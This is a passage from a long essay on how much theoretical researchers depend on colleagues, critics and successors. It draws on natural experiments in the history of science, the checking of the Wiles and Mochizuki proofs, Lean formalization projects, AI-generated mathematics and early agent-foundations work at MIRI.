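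His evidence is also thin for the strongest researchers, because the government had dismissed so many of them. A few pairs of researchers may have helped each other a great deal even though the average effect was near zero. Waldinger describes how Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr spent days and nights in Copenhagen in 1926 discussing the concepts of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg formulated his uncertainty principle early the next year, while Bohr was away on holiday.

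More fundamentally, the comparison can detect only losses that differed between departments. Suppose the departure of John von Neumann, whom the government dismissed in 1933, hurt mathematicians all over Germany because they had read his papers and written to him. Output would have fallen equally in Göttingen and Hamburg, and Waldinger's method would have treated the fall as a national trend. His result is therefore evidence that professors can do without a large local group, though they may still depend on colleagues elsewhere in their field.

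### Co-authors at other universities

Waldinger obtained very different results for co-authors, most of whom worked at other universities. In the 2009 version, losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average physicist's output by about 13 per cent and an average chemist's by about 16.5 per cent. Only recent partnerships mattered, since scientists whose last joint paper with the dismissed person dated from 1928 or earlier did not suffer. Physicists who had lost a prolific co-author recovered after some years.

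Part of this loss arises because two people who stop working together stop producing joint papers. Waldinger therefore left out every paper that a scientist had written with the dismissed co-author. Output of the remaining papers also fell, although a scientist who had lost only shared work should have had more time for other projects. Waldinger suggests that co-authors also discuss work they do not intend to publish together, and that a productive partner may encourage a scientist to work harder.

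The contrast between co-authors and local colleagues explains why the studies of students and professors seem to conflict. In a summary of both results, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger argues that a local department matters much more to young researchers because, unlike professors, they do not yet have a professional network outside it. German scientists in the 1930s often moved between universities, met at conferences and wrote to each other, so a professor who lost a local colleague could still get advice from the people he usually consulted.

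This explanation is plausible, though not the only one. Supervisors are expected to suggest problems to their students and read their drafts, but they don't owe fellow professors that help. Whichever explanation is right, an isolated number theorist at a small college is better off than she looks if she trained elsewhere, though her college would be a poor place to train her successor.

Waldinger's result also weakens the idea that e-mail has made local colleagues less important. He cites Kim, Morse and Zingales, who found that colleagues in economics and finance departments helped one another in the 1970s and 1980s but not in the 1990s, and thought cheaper communication might be the reason. German professors seem not to have depended on local colleagues even when they had only the post for reaching distant ones. Waldinger adds that the study of economists did not account for good researchers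 choosing the same departments, which could have produced the apparent benefit in the earlier decades.

The co-author results cannot be used to compare theory with experiment. The figure for physics combines theorists with experimenters, and only one mathematician who stayed in Germany had lost a co-author, which is too few for an estimate. Evidence on co-authors in mathematics had to come from a later event.

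### People and buildings

A department could lose most of its research even if its remaining professors worked as well as before. The 41 mathematicians dismissed in 1933 and 1934 were 18 per cent of the total but had produced 47 per cent of the output, measured by citations. At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without Jewish influence. Hilbert answered, "There is really none any more," according to an account that Waldinger quotes.

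*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared departments that had lost scientists in the dismissals with departments that had lost buildings to bombing in the Second World War. When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists, but only to about the 48th after losing the physical capital.

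The difference in how long the effects lasted may matter more than the difference in their size. A government can rebuild a laboratory with plans and money, but a department has to persuade new people to come, and good candidates may not want to join one that has just lost its best members. This could explain why, as Waldinger also found, the dismissal of star scientists caused much larger falls in output. A department that cannot replace the people it has lost can also become much worse even if the output of those who stayed holds steady.

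These figures are averages over science departments, so they don't show whether bombing affected mathematicians less than chemists, as one would expect. They also come from a time when most equipment was much cheaper, and losing a particle accelerator might now harm a physics department more than losing a tenth of its physicists. Still, in the mid-twentieth century individual scientists were harder to replace than buildings even in disciplines with laboratories, which counts against the idea that experimental fields depend on equipment and only theoretical fields depend on individuals.

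The war in Ukraine has caused similar losses. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. They also report that about 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22 per cent of top universities had suffered physical damage, and collaboration with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 per cent. These losses happened at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall in papers. The figures also don't separate theorists from experimenters.

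### Soviet mathematicians abroad and at home

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (2012). If more colleagues make mathematicians more productive, American mathematicians should have benefited. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work and those whose research did not.

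The American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing actively, and less likely to write what Borjas and Doran call "home run" papers. The Soviet émigrés' papers made up for the fall in American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased total output. The effects varied by country, depending on how many émigrés arrived and how closely the country's mathematicians were connected to the international market for publications.

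Competition for posts and journal space can produce this result even if the newcomers' ideas help everyone. Suppose that the journals in one branch of mathematics publish 100 papers a year, all by Americans. Émigrés arrive and write 30 papers good enough to displace American ones. The Americans now publish 70 papers, although they may be learning from the newcomers and working as well as ever. The total is still 100, so a count of papers would show no gain for the field, even if the 30 new papers were much better than the ones they replaced.

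Careers nevertheless suffered. A mathematician who leaves research because she can't find a post no longer contributes to the field, however good the ideas around her. How much a field gains from growing therefore depends partly on whether posts and journals grow with it. Funding additional posts may have a different effect from an influx of several hundred mathematicians into a country that has jobs for only some of them.

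Competition over problems may also be especially severe in mathematics. Two laboratories that measure the same quantity can both publish, and their agreement makes the result more reliable. But a mathematician who proves a theorem a month after someone else usually has little to publish, unless the method is new. If more people work on the same conjecture, they may prove it sooner but have fewer successes per person.

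In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union and distinguished between three kinds of colleagues: those who work on similar ideas, those who work in the same place and those who write papers together. Each time a mathematician emigrated, some of those who stayed lost a competitor, others lost a departmental colleague, and a few lost a co-author.

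They found strong competition between people who worked on similar ideas, but mathematicians benefited from high-quality researchers who worked directly with them. This shows that mathematicians can depend on co-authors too, which Waldinger could not establish from the German evidence. Together with the fall in competing Americans' productivity, it also suggests that mathematicians do not necessarily help each other just by working in the same subfield. A VoxEU column on the study argued that policy should therefore focus on collaboration, which might turn competition for scarce resources into a gain for everyone.

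This evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence from the dismissals. The Nazi government dismissed people under a law unrelated to their mathematics, whereas Soviet mathematicians chose to leave and foreign universities chose whom to hire. A mathematician with sought-after co-authors may have differed from her colleagues in other ways. The economic collapse also made research harder for everyone who stayed, though that alone should not have made losing a co-author more harmful than losing a competitor.

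Agrawal and colleagues found that teams also grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong. Western mathematicians in those subfields may therefore have needed partners more at the same time as they faced more rivals.

### The deaths of leading life scientists

The closest comparison from an experimental field is in the life sciences. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover.

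This is smaller than the fall Waldinger estimated for German physicists and chemists, but the figures are not directly comparable because the disciplines, decades and measures of output differ. A biologist in recent decades also probably had more co-authors to turn to than a German physicist in 1933. A scientist's death may also close a laboratory and cut off its samples and grants, a loss that a mathematician's co-authors would not face. Co-authors might therefore matter more in experimental fields, but no study here measures the loss in the same way for both.

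The loss depended on more than shared equipment or effort. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the benefits of working with a star were confined to a particular area of ideas. Waldinger notes that Oettl, who extended their study, found large losses when the scientist who died had been especially helpful to co-authors, not only when he had been very productive. This helpfulness is close to what theorists need from someone they discuss ideas with. A funder who decided which posts to keep by counting each researcher's own papers would overlook it, and might cut the person on whom several others relied.

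A star scientist's death can also make room for other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, collaborators published fewer papers in that scientist's area, while other scientists published markedly more. In an earlier version, which covered 452 deaths, the average increase was 8.6 per cent. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not previously worked in the area. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

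The newcomers may have stayed away while the star was alive because they expected a hostile reception, or because the star's approach left little room for theirs. If so, an eminent scientist can help her collaborators while reducing the variety of approaches in the field. This resembles the problem in Zollman's model, where too much attention to the same results leads a community to give up an option too early.

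The findings for biology are a poor guide to how a small theoretical field would recover from a leading member's death, because a field can gain from newcomers only if some arrive. The life sciences are very large, and thousands of people in neighbouring areas have enough training to enter a new one. In a theoretical field of forty people, with its own vocabulary and few posts, the death might leave her collaborators without a partner and bring nobody in.

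### Scientists cut off from foreign journals

The dismissals and deaths removed individual colleagues but left most of a scientist's wider field in place, while the First World War came closer to dividing the field itself. Fighting interrupted contact between scientists on opposing sides, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to test how much scientists depend on recent work from other countries.

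They first checked that less knowledge was crossing the border. After 1914, scientists cited less of the recent research from abroad. The titles of their papers also became less similar to those of foreign papers, as measured by latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together. Both changes would be expected if scientists in the two camps no longer knew what the others were working on.

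Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the newest research from abroad with scientists who had relied on the newest research from home. Both groups may have lost students, money and time to the war, but only those who relied on foreign work lost their main source of new results, and their productivity fell relative to the other group's. Losing access to foreign research reduced both the production of basic science and its use in new technology.

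The loss of foreign journals provides the strongest evidence here that researchers depend on a wider field as well as on a few close partners. A scientist who had relied on those journals could keep his post, laboratory and local colleagues and still do less research. Waldinger's comparison of German departments could not have detected such a loss, because scientists in every department would have shared it.

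The result does not separate theorists from experimenters. Theorists might suffer less, because they can sometimes rederive a result, whereas experimenters cannot guess what a foreign laboratory has measured. Or theorists might suffer more, because they have no data of their own to turn to when new theorems stop arriving. The comparison also can't isolate the value of reading, because scientists who lost foreign journals often lost foreign letters and visits as well, and with them the readers abroad who might have found mistakes in their work.

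## How theory depends on critics and shared formalisms

Most of the natural experiments relied on counts of papers, which miss much of what theorists gain from one another. Theorists need other people to find errors in their results, apply those results and teach them to the next generation, and each task may take a different number of people. Mathematicians have left good records of all three tasks, and now have software and AI systems that do part of the work.

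### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles worked alone and in secret for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Other mathematicians had already found a route to a proof. Any solution would yield an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ), and Ken Ribet had confirmed Gerhard Frey's guess that such a curve could not be modular. A modular curve is one that matches one of the highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Wiles could therefore prove the theorem by proving that all elliptic curves of this type are modular.

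Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), a journal editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking his part line by line with a French colleague, Luc Illusie, and emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a step. Wiles answered every question until late August, when one of his explanations did not satisfy them. He looked again and found a gap in the argument that he did not know how to fill.

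Wiles told few people, and did not release the manuscript to the mathematicians who wanted to help repair it. A friend urged him to find at least one person to discuss the problem with, and he chose Richard Taylor, a former student. They tried to patch the original method and then looked for alternatives, without success. In September 1994, while trying to see exactly why his method had failed, Wiles realized that it supplied what he needed for an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. He and Taylor finished the proof within weeks. Faltings (1995) wrote in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that their paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it".

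Wiles had the decisive idea for the repair himself, and might have had it without Taylor. He is much less likely to have found the gap by himself, since he had been confident enough to announce the proof. Only six referees covered the whole manuscript, and only two readers checked the part with the gap. But they could check it only because they had spent years on closely related mathematics, so number theory had to be large enough to produce such readers.

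Experts had widely accepted Wiles's proof before a line-by-line reading revealed the gap. In his essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston used the proof as an example of how mathematicians judge an argument by its main ideas. He wrote that experts quickly came to believe it was basically correct, long before anyone could check the details. The journal received his essay in October 1993, about two months after Katz and Illusie had found the problem, when most mathematicians still didn't know about it. The experts were right that the theorem was true, although Wiles did not yet have a complete proof.

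### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Finding an error is harder when few people can read the theory. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and claimed that it proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture is that when two whole numbers, a and b, have no common factor, their sum, c, is seldom much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than 9. More exactly, for any ε above zero, c exceeds the product raised to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

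Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains his strategy with a simplified model. He takes two copies of a number system and matches each x in one with xᴺ in the other. The matching preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. It also multiplies a number's height, the logarithm of its size, by N. Mochizuki claims to have a method of describing both copies in common terms, which shows that multiplying the height by N changes it by at most some amount C. If h is the height, then Nh ≤ h + C, so h is at most C/(N − 1). He applies an argument of this form to elliptic curves and derives the abc conjecture from the resulting bound.

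Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, objected in 2018. They reduced the theory to two copies and the link between them, and argued that a contradiction appears once one stops labelling the copies as different. Mochizuki answers that the labels are necessary and that Scholze and Stix left out the algorithms that allow the comparison. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, sides with the critics on the proof. In the discussion under Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), he compares the labels to running the two sides of a faulty equation on separate computers so that neither displays an error message.

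Mochizuki replied in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), where he attributes such objections to mathematical misunderstandings. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi says that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix are also wrong, and that his own theory includes Mochizuki's as a special case and repairs it. Woit reports that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and that the experts he consulted doubted that Joshi had a proof.

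Mathematicians usually resolve such disagreements quickly. One anonymous mathematician in the same discussion had pointed out eight to ten serious errors to other authors over a decade. The author typically defended the argument for a couple of days, then accepted that it had a gap and spent a few months trying to fix it. This is one person's recollection, but Wiles's response to Katz fits the pattern.

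Mochizuki has colleagues in Kyoto and elsewhere who have studied his theory and accept it, so the number of readers is not the main difficulty. Two readers, Katz and Illusie, were enough to find the gap in Wiles's proof, but they had learned their mathematics independently of Wiles, and other number theorists trusted their judgement. A theory whose only convinced readers learned it from its inventor may need a few more who did not. Mochizuki says such readers are hard to find because people will not study the papers in detail unless they are confident that the theory is right, and they cannot become confident without studying them.

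Mochizuki now hopes to end this impasse with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The first of five planned stages covers the disputed step, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. In April 2026 his group was still early in that stage, and its outline in code was not ready for release. Even when finished, this stage would show only that the corollary follows from the theorem as his group had stated it, and a critic could still dispute the theorem or its wording. Mochizuki accepts that the next stage, the proof of Theorem 3.11, matters more.

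A separate group of mathematicians in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada aims to formalize anabelian geometry, the field Mochizuki built on, and to verify his theory (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification*, 2026). The interim report they presented in July still listed remaining issues (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026).

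Lean may be able to settle the dispute only in Mochizuki's favor. The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in a comment on Woit's post that a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would end the main controversy at once. But if the attempts fail, Mochizuki can blame the people who made them. Nobody can use Lean to prove that his papers lack the key ideas of a proof, unless the conjecture is false.

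### Thurston's two fields

Correct results can also harm a field if nobody else can use them. Thurston began his career studying foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, much as a closed book consists of pages. He quickly proved several major theorems, including one giving a necessary and sufficient condition for a space to have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped choosing the subject.

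Thurston thought that interesting questions remained, and some evidence supports him. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field called for more work, because his method made the foliations hard to picture. More recently, G. Meigniez used Thurston's ideas to construct foliations in four or more dimensions in which every layer comes arbitrarily close to every point, which showed that a well-known theorem about three dimensions does not extend to higher ones.

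Thurston also blamed his papers, which relied on background knowledge that few readers had and included remarks that mystified most of them, such as one about the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He had also assumed that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, but he came to think they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove, since their careers depended on getting credit.

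He behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for a large class, the Haken manifolds. The proof used hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists regarded as an obscure side branch. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin to follow. For other parts it was the other way round, and some would have taken an hour to explain to anyone there.

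He therefore spent most of his time explaining the background. He sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars around the world worked through them, sometimes spending three weeks on the details of one section. He was slow to publish his proofs, which left room for other people to find different ones. By the time he wrote the essay, many mathematicians understood the subject and research was thriving. Perelman later proved the full conjecture by a different method.

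Far fewer people checked the proof than learned to use the ideas. When Thurston published papers with the main parts of the proof, he received almost no comments on them. Other mathematicians accepted the theorem largely because it satisfied a few experts to whom he had explained it at length. The 1,200 people on the mailing list were mostly learning a way of thinking that they could apply to their own problems.

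Thurston's comparison relies on his memory of his own career, and he wrote partly to answer an article whose description of his work he disputed. Three-dimensional spaces may also have been a richer subject than foliations. But his explanation of why researchers left foliations is plausible, and it resembles one possible reason why newcomers entered areas of biology only after a leading scientist had died. A small theoretical field may be particularly vulnerable, because one very productive member can use up most of the problems that others could have solved.

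### Successors

Papers are a poor way to pass a theory on to successors. Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in a few minutes, while the same proof takes an hour in a lecture to specialists and hours or days to read as a paper. In conversation, people can draw, gesture and concentrate on whatever the listener finds difficult. A group in regular contact can therefore keep alive ideas that its papers hardly mention, but people who learn the subject later tend to pick up the formalism without the intuitions behind it.

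The historian David Kaiser found a similar reliance on personal contact in theoretical physics. His book *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that help physicists keep track of the terms in a calculation about interacting particles. When Richard Feynman presented them in 1948, they baffled his audience. Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method from Feynman in person, published rules for using the diagrams and taught the method to young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They then taught it to colleagues and students at their next jobs. Although anyone could read Dyson's papers, physicists generally learned to use the diagrams from someone who already did.

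The diagrams required only a pencil, so the cost of materials cannot explain this pattern. The pattern suggests that people need teachers to learn even an exact, published method, although one experienced user may be enough to start a new group.

Invariant theory is the best-known example of a mathematical field whose specialists ran out of successors. They studied algebraic expressions that stay the same when one changes the variables. For example, b² − 4ac has the same value for ax² + bx + c as for the polynomial obtained by replacing x with x + 1. The subject flourished in the nineteenth century. In *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), the sociologist Charles Fisher argued that it died because its specialists trained too few students who stayed in it. Mathematicians often say instead that David Hilbert ended it around 1890 by solving its central problem, but Fisher noted that people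 continued to publish on invariants for decades. Paul Gordan, one of the field's leading figures, supervised Emmy Noether's doctorate on invariants, but she soon moved to abstract algebra and made her name there.

The two explanations are compatible, since students may have gone elsewhere because Hilbert's new methods looked more promising. Mathematicians were later able to revive parts of invariant theory because the old papers still existed. A lack of successors can therefore interrupt a theory for a long time without destroying it.

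Wiles's subject did not have this problem. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he needed only part of the conjecture that all elliptic curves are modular. Times Higher Education reported that three of his former students, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, proved the rest with Christophe Breuil in 1999.

A field needs few recruits to maintain its size. If researchers work for 35 years on average, a field of forty people needs slightly more than one recruit a year, and a field of five needs one every seven years. But if the smaller field's one recruit leaves for another subject, as Noether did, the field may gain nobody for 14 years. By then two of the five will probably have retired, leaving fewer people able to train a successor.

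### How Lean lets strangers work together

A mathematician who builds on a colleague's result must either check it or trust the colleague, unless software such as Lean checks the proof. In Lean, a contributor writes the exact statement of a theorem and then a proof, often using commands that search for suitable steps. Lean translates both into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and the theorems it has already checked.

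In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician who needs a lemma she has not proved can state it, type "sorry" in place of the proof, and carry on as if it were true. A stranger can fill in the proof later. She does not have to read his proof or know anything about him, because the software's kernel checks that it proves exactly the statement she used.

Terence Tao organized a prominent test in 2023, just after he, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved a version of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Their version concerns sets of strings of 0s and 1s, which are added digit by digit without carrying. If the sums of all pairs of members form a set not much larger than the original, then a limited number of shifted copies of a subspace, a very regular kind of set, cover the original. The four mathematicians shared the paper on 9 November, and Quanta Magazine's *A Team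 of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023) reports that the Lean version was complete on 5 December.

Plus Magazine's *Proof assistants part 2* reports that about thirty people took part, including some who were not mathematicians. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), Tao estimated that he wrote only about 5 per cent of the code. He spent most of his time coordinating the others and organizing a "blueprint", a plan that divided the proof into small lemmas. Many contributors proved one lemma without understanding the whole argument or knowing the field. The group found only minor typos in the original paper.

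Four people had written the proof, and about thirty then translated it, so Lean made more people able to help but did not reduce the number needed. The project was also an unusually favourable case. Johan Commelin, another participant, noted that a famous team and an important conjecture attracted volunteers whom a less well-known theorist might not find. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, added that papers in this branch of mathematics stay fairly close to the axioms, whereas a paper in his own field may depend on thousands of pages of earlier work.

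The Equational Theories Project went further, because its members used Lean to find new results together (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*). They studied magmas, which are sets with an operation, ∘, that combines any two members into a third. Some magmas obey laws such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x. The members took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second, which made 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

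A single counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. For example, the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, does not imply the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). If x ∘ y is the average of x and y, the commutative law always holds, but (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 is 2 and 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) is 1.

More than fifty contributors answered all the questions between September 2024 and April 2025. About 37 per cent of the implications were true. Contributors had to prove only 10,657 of these directly, because the rest followed from them. For instance, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Of the 13.9 million false implications, they could refute 13.6 million with magmas of four members or fewer. The hardest implication took several months to settle, and the final proof had about 4,000 lines of code from several people.

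In the Polymath projects, human moderators had to read each contribution and fit it into the argument. Nobody could have done this for 22 million statements from people who mostly did not know each other, so Lean checked the proofs instead. But programs outside Lean worked out which further implications followed from the proved ones, so participants still had to trust some unverified code.

The project also needed a good deal of management. Organizers assigned tasks, reviewed definitions, repaired software and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior postdocs of a large experiment, and warn that a project with too few organizers at the start may end up with poor design choices that are hard to undo. Participants in their own project developed a theory of one type of magma before realizing that Lean's mathematical library already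 contained the concept. A shared formalism can thus let theorists divide their labour as experimenters do, but they then need similar organization.

Lean is shared equipment that somebody has to build and pay for. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), for several years only its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and one student, Sebastian Ullrich, added code to it. In 2021 Scholze, the critic of Mochizuki's proof, asked Lean's users to check a complicated proof of his own, and they confirmed the results. That autumn a donor gave 20 million dollars for a centre devoted to Lean. Contributors add what interests them to Lean's library, so a theorist in a neglected area may have to formalize a great deal of background before she can start on her own theorem.

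### AI systems as provers and checkers

By 2026 AI systems could do much of this work without volunteers. In August a small team at the AI company Anthropic set agents based on its Claude models to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked in parallel, wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They finished in eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities.

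The agents used Lean's library and code from an effort that Buzzard had begun at Imperial College London in 2024, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes as a multi-year community project. They also left work for people to do. A researcher with public funding to formalize the theorem, quoted by the online forum commenter ajs1998 (2026), says that the new code goes well beyond what he had promised to prove, but that he had also promised other things, including contributions to Lean's shared code.

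AI systems can also produce new proofs. In August OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

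OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's explanation that its own audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding them.

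Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries that some of the proofs nobody has verified in Lean may contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, people can judge the model only by its successes, just as people who judge isolation by the careers of Perelman and Zhang leave out the isolated mathematicians who failed.

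Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era.

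At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to read all 722. AI systems can therefore add many theorems to a field without adding people who understand them. Readers don't have to check a proof verified in Lean, but they still have to learn its ideas. Thurston thought one of the worst possible outcomes was to present "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners", and a correct but unreadable manuscript comes close to this. AI systems could reduce the problem by explaining results better, and OpenAI has promised clearer explanations, along with workshops on the results.

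It may also take a knowledgeable person to recognize whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Finding them was useful, but it took someone who knew the list well to recognize that the solutions were not new.

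### Right proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Bolan and colleagues note that only human review can catch mistakes of this kind. Suppose somebody wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but mistakenly defines a prime as any number not divisible by 2. Every pair of neighbouring odd numbers, such as 7 and 9, would then count. Lean would accept a very short proof, even though it made no progress on the conjecture.

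How much people have to review depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem refers only to whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check the one line that people wrote for Anthropic's agents. The agents may have defined thousands of other things in the proof, but a bad definition there does no harm if the kernel confirms that the final statement follows. The abc conjecture is also easy to state, so Chow thought a complete Lean proof would end the dispute whatever people thought of Mochizuki's labels.

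Much theoretical work consists of finding the right definition. Thurston listed several ways to think about the derivative of a function, such as a slope, a rate of change or the best straight-line approximation near a point. Mathematicians can test a formal definition against all of these. They have fewer such tests for a new concept, and a definition can be precise and consistent but still leave out what made the concept interesting. Researchers in agent foundations have no agreed definition of an agent or a goal. A proof checker can work only after somebody has proposed a definition, and judging the proposal requires other people who have thought hard about the same concept.

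## Agent foundations as a small theoretical field

Agent foundations is small enough that one can trace who helped with each result. McAleese counted only eight full-time researchers at its three active organizations in 2025, and much of its best-known work came from a now-disbanded team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team's history offers evidence about how much theorists gain from one another and whether a line of research survives when its main employer abandons it.

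### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published the theory of logical induction, which concerns the probabilities one should give to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Most people would say that a digit of pi too far out for any computer to reach has a 1 in 10 chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this reasonable uncertainty, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, and anything that follows from what you already know must have a probability of 1.

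Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are acceptable if no trader who follows a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If a share in a statement costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure to receive $1, because one of the two must be true. The trader can repeat this every day until the prices change. Similarly, if 30 per cent of the statements in an unpredictable sequence are true but shares in them cost 50 cents each, a trader who sells one share in each gains 20 cents per share on average, so acceptable prices must move towards 30 cents.

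The work took about three years, according to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In December 2013 he described an early proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a clever person from a local meetup for readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Demski said the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to one of his own, and Garrabrant came to agree that Demski's version was better. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. They started a study group, but abandoned the approach after finding a serious flaw in it.

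After visiting MIRI in August 2014, Garrabrant set himself a more exact goal: to find an algorithm that gave the right probabilities to statements whose truth looks random to any fast program, such as whether a certain enormous number begins with a 1. The group failed for six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that worked, but it was ugly, and its probabilities did not obviously converge over time. The probabilities from Demski's algorithm did converge, so the next goal was a single algorithm with both properties. Over the following months Garrabrant attended a MIRI workshop and a summer programme, and presented a cleaner algorithm at a seminar in Berkeley. Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, solved part of the problem, and Garrabrant used a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for something else.

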